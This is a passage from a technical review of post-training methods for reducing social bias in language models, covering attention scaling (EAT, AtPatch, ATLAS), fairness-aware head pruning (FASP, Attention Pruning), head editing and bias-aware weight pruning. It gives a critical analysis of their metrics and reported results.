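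Running time is a better argument for EAT. Zayed and colleagues put it at 100% of the untreated model's, against about 200% for EAR and 237% to 285% for CDA. The higher figures include training the biased model as well as the fairer one, so the comparison suits someone who already has a trained classifier. Anyone starting from scratch could skip the biased model, and EAR would then take about as long as ordinary training. EAT's 100% also leaves out the search for β. On Twitter and Jigsaw, where a tenth of the data is for validation, trying 101 values is equivalent to about ten passes over the full dataset, though without the slower step of updating the model.

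The authors acknowledge the limits of DP and of the template sentences, including the absence of non-binary people. They also warn that someone could choose the factor to make a model more biased.

### Other kinds of bias

To test whether a constant that reduces gender bias also reduces other biases, Zayed and colleagues chose β using gender bias alone and then measured bias about other groups. They combined each of several post-training methods with six kinds of training (ordinary training, EAR, CDA, CDS, instance weighting and gender blindness, which removes gender words). They used two models and three datasets, for a total of 36 scenarios. EAT ranked first more often than any other post-training method. All the methods except random perturbation of the model lowered AUC by at most 3.5%.

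The ranking uses the pinned AUC equality difference. A classifier might give every sentence about gay people too high a toxicity score and still rank those sentences correctly among themselves, so their AUC alone would look perfect. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) explains that the original pinned AUC avoids this by taking half its sentences from the group and half at random from the whole dataset, so that the inflated scores disrupt the ranking of sentences.

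The paper, whose authors include the inventors of pinned AUC, also reports a serious flaw in the metric. When Borkan and colleagues removed half of the harmless sentences containing "gay", an old toxicity classifier's pinned AUC for that group rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the classifier had not changed. The metric works only when every group has the same proportion of toxic sentences. The template set from Dixon and colleagues meets that condition, so the flaw should not distort results on it.

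Counting how often EAT ranked first gives narrow and large wins equal weight. The count also doesn't show whether bias fell for each group, so it is only moderate evidence that a β chosen for gender works elsewhere.

### From classifiers to text generators

Zayed and colleagues also applied EAT to the 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameter versions of GPT-Neo. They gave the models prompts from BOLD and measured the toxicity of the continuations, which were up to 50 tokens long, for gender, race, religion, profession and political ideology. EAT reduced toxicity with little effect on perplexity. Because of limited resources, the only other post-training method they tested on these models was random perturbation, which is a weak baseline. It raised toxicity by between 0.4% and 8% and greatly increased perplexity.

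A model's overall toxicity can fall without the gap between groups shrinking. Suppose its average toxicity is 0.10 for one religion and 0.20 for another, and a change lowers these to 0.05 and 0.15. The overall level has fallen by a third, but the gap is still 0.10, and the second religion's score is now three times the first's instead of twice. The BOLD results show that EAT can make a generator less toxic, but not that it makes the generator treat groups more equally, which is the definition of fairness used in the classifier experiments.

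In one example from the paper, the original model continued a sentence about the United Nation of Islam by calling it a terrorist group, while the model with EAT called it a religious organisation based in Los Angeles. But the models generate words partly at random, so two outputs could differ this much without any change to attention.

Zayed and colleagues checked for side effects by running the smallest GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found no substantial loss. Narrower attention improved the scores on five tests, including HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A model this small can solve very few of the maths problems even with its attention unchanged, so such tests would hardly reveal any damage and are weak evidence that larger models would be unharmed.

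### Later repairs that pick their target

Two newer methods also change attention without retraining the model, but they act on particular words and can change which token gets the most attention.

*AtPatch* (Weng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that biased models "over-attend" to a protected attribute such as race or gender. The researchers train a small detector on examples where changing the attribute changes the prediction and examples where it doesn't. When the model processes a new input, the detector uses the attention in each layer to estimate the probability that each token is receiving abnormal attention. If no probability exceeds 0.1, the model runs as usual. Otherwise, AtPatch replaces the attention to the flagged token with the average from normal examples and rescales the rest.

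Suppose a token gives 0.7 of its attention to a person's gender and 0.2 and 0.1 to two other facts, and the normal share for gender is 0.2. AtPatch sets the first weight to 0.2 and multiplies the other two by 0.8/0.3, which gives 0.53 and 0.27. In one test on age, the full method reduced unfairness from the original model's 19.04% to 0.11%, but without the rescaling it fell only to 9.31%.

Those figures are the share of cases in which the prediction changes when only the protected attribute changes. Unlike DP, this measure doesn't let opposite errors cancel. Across seven tests on three datasets of personal and financial records, average unfairness fell from 9.93% to 0.04%, while accuracy went from 79.20% to 79.17%. The three rival methods left unfairness between 2.03% and 2.83%. Preparing the detector takes under two minutes. AtPatch adds 0.1 milliseconds to a 0.5-millisecond inference time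 when it detects nothing, and adds 0.8 milliseconds when it intervenes.

The near-zero result is less impressive than it looks, because deleting the protected attribute from every record would bring this measure to exactly 0. Weng and colleagues do not compare AtPatch with that simple remedy. The measure would also miss a model that treats women worse because of details that correlate with gender, such as occupation. Records also make the task easier because the attribute always has its own field, whereas in ordinary text gender may appear in names, pronouns and job titles. Weng and colleagues did test AtPatch on film reviews, but against a backdoor (a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training) rather than social bias.

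Text is the setting for Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Attention Speaks Volumes*. They study questions that name two people and don't give enough information to choose between them. In one example, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a cab, and the question asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. Their method, ATLAS, works separately on each prompt:

1. Find which of the two people the model is more likely to name.
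2. Rank the layers by how much attention the last token of the prompt pays to that person, and take the top three.
3. In the highest-ranked layer, multiply that attention by a factor between 0.01 and 1, and search for the factor that brings the two probabilities closest together.
4. Repeat the search in the other two layers.

Attention to the two people was concentrated around the last third of the model's layers. Changing the three layers that ATLAS selected reduced bias more than changing three random ones. The measure of success is the average of exp(1 − b), where b is the probability of the more likely answer divided by that of the other. A score of 1 means the model has no preference. On BBQ questions about age, GPT-J's score rose from 0.31 to 0.75. If every question had the same ratio, b would have fallen from about 2.2 to 1.3. Scores also rose for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and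 perplexity increased by an average of only 0.34%.

ATLAS adjusts its factor on each question to improve the ratio used to compute its score, so some improvement is almost guaranteed. The comparison with random layers and the lead of 0.10 over PASTA, which reweights attention in heads chosen in advance, are more informative. The correction also reversed the preference on many prompts. In the age category, GPT-J switched to the other person on 59% of prompts. Neither answer is right when the text doesn't say who had trouble with the phone. If the text did say, evening out the probabilities would be a mistake, so a user must know that the question is ambiguous before applying ATLAS.

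This precision takes more work than using a single β. ATLAS may need 33 trials for one prompt, whereas EAT uses the same β for every input once someone has chosen it. The newer methods also need more information, since ATLAS requires the names of the two candidates and AtPatch requires examples with the protected attribute marked. EAR needs no such information, and EAT needs it only while choosing β, because calculating DP means swapping gender words.

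## Removing the attention heads that add to bias

EAT applies the same factor to every attention head. In *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers* (AAAI 2024), Zayed and colleagues instead look for the heads that make a text generator biased and switch them off. Like EAT, their method (FASP) works on a trained model and needs no further training.

### Why researchers remove heads

Researchers prune models mainly to make them smaller and faster. Structured pruning removes whole components, such as heads or layers. It usually speeds a model up more than removing individual weights does, but it also harms performance more. Work in 2019 showed that a model's performance collapses without some of its heads but hardly changes without others.

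Earlier methods kept the heads that mattered most for performance and ignored fairness. When Zayed and colleagues pruned by perplexity alone, the models mostly kept their language ability, but their bias did not consistently fall. *Attention Pruning*, a later paper by Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025), also found that the effect on bias varied. Removing the heads with the smallest weights raised Llama 2's gender bias from 0.400 to 0.474, while removing those with the smallest gradients lowered GPT-J's from 0.446 to 0.370.

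### Two scores for each head

FASP switches off one head at a time and measures two changes:

bias score = bias with the head − bias without it

perplexity score = perplexity with the head − perplexity without it

Bias here is the toxicity gap, and perplexity comes from WikiText-2. A positive bias score means that the gap shrinks without the head, so the head adds to bias. A negative perplexity score means that the model predicts text worse without the head, so it needs the head. The procedure is then:

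1. Compute every head's perplexity score.
2. Protect the share γ of heads with the lowest perplexity scores.
3. Compute the bias scores of the other heads.
4. Remove those with the highest bias scores, up to a share α of all the heads in the model.

Take an invented model with 10 heads, a perplexity of 20 and a bias of 0.40, and set γ = 0.3 and α = 0.2:

| Head | Perplexity score | Bias score | Outcome |
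|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.0 | +0.10 | protected |
| 2 | −3.0 | −0.02 | protected |
| 3 | −2.0 | +0.01 | protected |
| 4 | −0.5 | +0.06 | removed |
| 5 | −0.3 | +0.04 | removed |
| 6 | −0.2 | +0.02 | kept |
| 7 | −0.1 | 0.00 | kept |
| 8 | −0.1 | −0.01 | kept |
| 9 | 0.0 | −0.03 | kept |
| 10 | +0.1 | −0.05 | kept |

FASP keeps head 1, which adds the most to bias, because removing it would raise perplexity from 20 to 26. With α = 0.5, FASP would remove heads 4 to 8, even though head 8 reduces bias, because the algorithm removes a fixed number of heads whether or not they all add to bias.

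Reversing the ranking would remove heads 9 and 10 and probably make the model more biased. Zayed and colleagues acknowledge this risk of misuse, as they do for EAT and CAIRO.

Testing heads one at a time is slow. Llama 2 has 1,024 heads, and Dasu and colleagues needed about 13 minutes on one graphics card to measure its bias and perplexity once. At that rate, testing every head would take about nine days, or slightly less because FASP doesn't need bias scores for the protected heads. The tests are independent, so they can run on several cards at once.

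The scores also miss interactions between heads. If two heads carry the same stereotype, switching off either one may change little because the other still has its effect, so both could score near zero and be kept. Zayed and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of removing several heads isn't the sum of their individual effects, but they argue from their results that the approximation works well enough.

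### Results on six models

Zayed and colleagues used a fifth of the HolisticBias prompts for validation and the rest for testing. They tried values of γ between 0.2 and 0.7, with a narrower range for the two largest models, and ran everything with three random seeds. These are the reductions they report:

| Model | Parameters | Heads | γ | Fall in gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 88 million | 72 | 0.3 | 19% |
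| GPT-2 | 137 million | 144 | 0.3 | 19.5% |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 144 | 0.3 | 39.5% |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 384 | 0.6 | 34.7% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 448 | 0.3 | 23% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1,024 | 0.3 | 8% |

"Gender bias" here means differences among HolisticBias's binary, cisgender, non-binary, queer and transgender subgroups, so these figures don't show whether FASP makes a model treat women and men more equally.

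The five baselines were pruning by weight size, by gradient size, at random, by perplexity score alone and by bias score alone. Pruning by bias score alone gave the fairest models in most cases but often raised perplexity beyond acceptable levels. Random pruning often made the model collapse. Only FASP consistently reduced bias while keeping perplexity fairly low, so both scores are needed.

The sample outputs in the appendix are weaker evidence. When GPT-2 continued a prompt from a "trans femme" speaker, its output scored 0.10 for toxicity with FASP and at least 0.79 with four of the baselines. But in an example about Native American parents, Zayed and colleagues call the output of bias-only pruning non-toxic, although it scored 0.57, higher than two outputs they call toxic.

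Llama 2, the largest and newest of the six models, improved least, even though its original bias was about the same as that of the other five in Dasu and colleagues' measurements. All six are base models, which have had no training to follow instructions or refuse requests, so the results may not carry over to chatbots. The only measure of ability is perplexity on Wikipedia text, which could miss damage to reasoning or factual knowledge. All the bias scores come from HolisticBias, one of the tests that correlated poorly with others before CAIRO.

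### Do the same heads drive several biases?

Zayed and colleagues also scored the heads of the three smallest models for bias about race, religion, sexual orientation and nationality. Heads that added to one kind of bias tended to add to the others, except for religion. Bias about religion had either no correlation or a slightly negative one with the other kinds, depending on the model.

They then listed the 20% of GPT-2's heads with the most effect on each bias. Head 136 was on all five lists, head 133 was on four, and many others were on two or three. Much of this overlap could be chance. If the lists were unrelated, about one of the 144 heads would be on exactly four lists, and about 37 would be on two or three. Only head 136 stands out, since a head would be on all five lists by chance in only about one in 20 such comparisons.

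The correlations are better evidence of a shared cause, but that cause may not be prejudice. A head that makes all of a model's output more toxic will tend to widen every toxicity gap. In *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one version of the method, which edits the weights behind toxic words, reduced GPT-2's gap by 72.3% and its average toxicity by 70.9%. The gap therefore hardly changed relative to average toxicity. Zayed and colleagues don't report average toxicity for FASP, so some of its gains may also come from making the model less toxic overall.

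Removing heads to reduce gender bias also reduced bias about race, nationality and sexual orientation in all three models. Religion bias fell in GPT-2 and the small GPT-Neo but rose slightly in DistilGPT-2, where the gender and religion scores were negatively correlated. Anyone who prunes for one kind of bias therefore needs to measure the others afterwards.

### Searching over combinations of heads

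Attention Pruning, which Dasu and colleagues presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026, tries to account for the interactions that FASP ignores. Llama 2's heads can be removed in 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations, and the researchers could test only about five an hour on the model directly. They therefore measured the bias and perplexity of 27,493 randomly pruned versions and trained two small neural networks to predict both from the list of removed heads. Each prediction takes about a third of a millisecond.

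The search starts from a random combination and switches one head on or off at a time. Its aim is to minimise

cost = ε × predicted bias + (1 − ε) × predicted perplexity

where both predictions are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and ε sets the weight given to bias. The search always accepts a change that lowers the cost. It sometimes accepts one that raises it, less often as time goes on, so that it doesn't get stuck on the first fairly good combination. This technique is called simulated annealing.

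Dasu and colleagues compared the method directly with FASP on the same six models. Each cell gives gender bias and then perplexity, and lower is better for both:

| Model | Untreated | FASP | Attention Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.428 / 65.33 | 0.310 / 78.21 | 0.288 / 74.89 |
| GPT-2 | 0.402 / 43.59 | 0.270 / 58.13 | 0.255 / 52.07 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.399 / 35.63 | 0.221 / 47.24 | 0.241 / 41.91 |
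| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.435 / 17.42 | 0.339 / 19.39 | 0.285 / 18.55 |
| GPT-J | 0.446 / 11.70 | 0.288 / 13.23 | 0.264 / 13.17 |
| Llama 2 | 0.400 / 6.78 | 0.342 / 6.78 | 0.316 / 7.22 |

Attention Pruning has lower bias and lower perplexity than FASP on four of the six models. FASP has lower bias on the small GPT-Neo and lower perplexity on Llama 2. The differences in bias are mostly small, and Attention Pruning's lead of 0.015 on GPT-2 is less than either method's standard deviation. Attention Pruning also needs much more computation. Collecting about 27,000 samples and training the predictors took about 1,900 GPU hours, compared with roughly 220 for testing Llama 2's heads one at a time at 13 minutes each.

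The comparison is also a useful check on FASP by another team. FASP reduced bias in all six models, and Llama 2 again improved least, by 14.5%. But perplexity rose by about a third in GPT-2 and the small GPT-Neo, which is more than the "slight decrease in performance" that Zayed and colleagues describe. This is partly because Dasu and colleagues chose the α that gave the lowest bias, whatever the perplexity. Their description of FASP also has the perplexity scores sorted in the wrong direction, which would protect the least useful heads. This is probably only an error in the text, because running FASP that way should have raised Llama 2's perplexity, which didn't change.

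On GPT-2, the best result from random pruning had a bias of 0.292 and a perplexity of 56.25, both surprisingly close to FASP's. On the small GPT-Neo, random pruning had the lowest bias of all, 0.168, but its perplexity was 54 million, which means the model was producing gibberish.

Attention Pruning also reduced bias about race, nationality, sexual orientation and age in every model. Dasu and colleagues didn't test religion, where FASP had its one setback.

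### An audit of "bias heads"

In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) questions how researchers validate claims about biased heads, including those for FASP and Attention Pruning. Alam reproduces only DiffHeads, a method that Han, Song and colleagues (2025) present in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*. Han and colleagues ask a model questions that make it choose between social groups, such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, then switch off heads that contribute strongly to unfair answers but not to fair ones. They reported that this reduced unfairness by 49.4% when models answered directly.

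Alam found no such reduction in Qwen-2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off one set of heads seemed to reduce Llama's rate of unfair answers by 0.127, but 31% of the model's output became unclassifiable. Alam also switched off ten random sets of heads in each model, taken from the same layers as the selected ones. Qwen's rate of unfair answers, 0.762 before any change, ranged from 0.641 to 1.000 across the nine sets that left its output usable. Comparing a method with only one random set could therefore make it look either effective or useless.

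The audit used 60 questions to identify the heads, while Han and colleagues used 2,516, so the smaller scale may explain part of the failure. The failure also doesn't refute FASP, which chooses heads by how removing them affects bias. But FASP's comparison with random pruning also relied on a small sample, since three seeds are too few to show how widely random results vary. Zayed and colleagues also measured perplexity only on Wikipedia text. Checking the quality of the continuations would show whether any of the fall in bias came from broken text.

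### Editing a head instead of removing it

A head that adds to bias may also do useful work, such as keeping track of which person a pronoun refers to. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, tries to separate the two. The method, ROBIN, ranks heads by how sensitive the model's confidence in a gendered pronoun is to each head's attention weights. This needs no separate test for each head. ROBIN then compares a head's output on up to 400 pairs of sentences that differ only in gender and finds the four directions in which the output changes most. When the model runs, ROBIN subtracts the part of the output that lies along those directions:

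new output = x − VᵀVx

where x is the original output and the rows of V are the directions. If a head's output is (3, 4) and the only bias direction is (1, 0), ROBIN changes the output to (0, 4), while switching off the head gives (0, 0).

Jahan compared the two approaches on 20 heads in each of four small models. She measured bias as the average difference in the model's confidence between the male and female versions of a sentence, on a scale from 0 to 100. In GPT-2, switching off the heads cut this gap from 15.34 to 10.50 and raised perplexity from 71 to 96. ROBIN cut the gap to 9.78 and raised perplexity to 76. In DistilGPT-2, switching off the heads cut the gap from 14.65 to 4.49 but raised perplexity from 126 to 312. ROBIN cut the gap less, to 6.95, but raised perplexity only to 135.

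The version that switches off heads doesn't protect the ones the model needs, so this is not a comparison with FASP. That version is closer to the bias-only pruning that also harmed Zayed and colleagues' models. ROBIN's results may be too favourable, since Jahan used the same set of sentences to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the gap. ROBIN showed no consistent improvement on a second test, StereoSet, and it makes the model 7% to 11% slower.

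### Pruning weights without adding bias

Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, start from the opposite concern, that pruning a model to save computing power can make it more biased. They remove individual weights and use pairs of sentences such as "Women don't know how to drive" and "Men don't know how to drive". For each layer, they choose and adjust the remaining weights to minimise

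½(change for sentence A)² + ½(change for sentence B)² + (change in the difference between A and B)²

Suppose a layer's outputs for the two sentences are 5 and 3. If pruning changes them to 6 and 4, the difference is still 2 and the error is 1. If pruning changes them to 6 and 2, each output has still moved by 1, but the difference has doubled to 4 and the error is 5. The last term therefore preserves the original model's difference between the two outputs. It should stop pruning from adding bias, but it isn't designed to remove existing bias.

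The researchers tested nine models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters on questions where the right answer is "not stated" because the text gives no evidence about either person. With a quarter of its weights removed, Qwen-2.5-7B answered 74.41% of the questions in the UnQover test correctly, compared with 70.60% with ordinary SparseGPT pruning and 73.17% with no pruning. Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.46%, twice the unpruned model's 30.10%. The formula doesn't explain a gain that large, and Proskurina and colleagues suggest it happened because Llama was less certain of its answers to begin with. Caution of any kind also raises the score, since a model that always answered "not stated" would get 100%.

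The method's advantage depends on the data used for pruning. When the researchers removed two of every four weights from Qwen, its UnQover score fell to 24.94%, below the 28.45% of ordinary SparseGPT. After they added 256 general conversations to the sentence pairs, the scores were 47.26% for their method and 42.46% for SparseGPT. They compared the method with three ways of pruning weights but not with FASP, so it is unclear whether removing heads or weights better balances fairness and ability.
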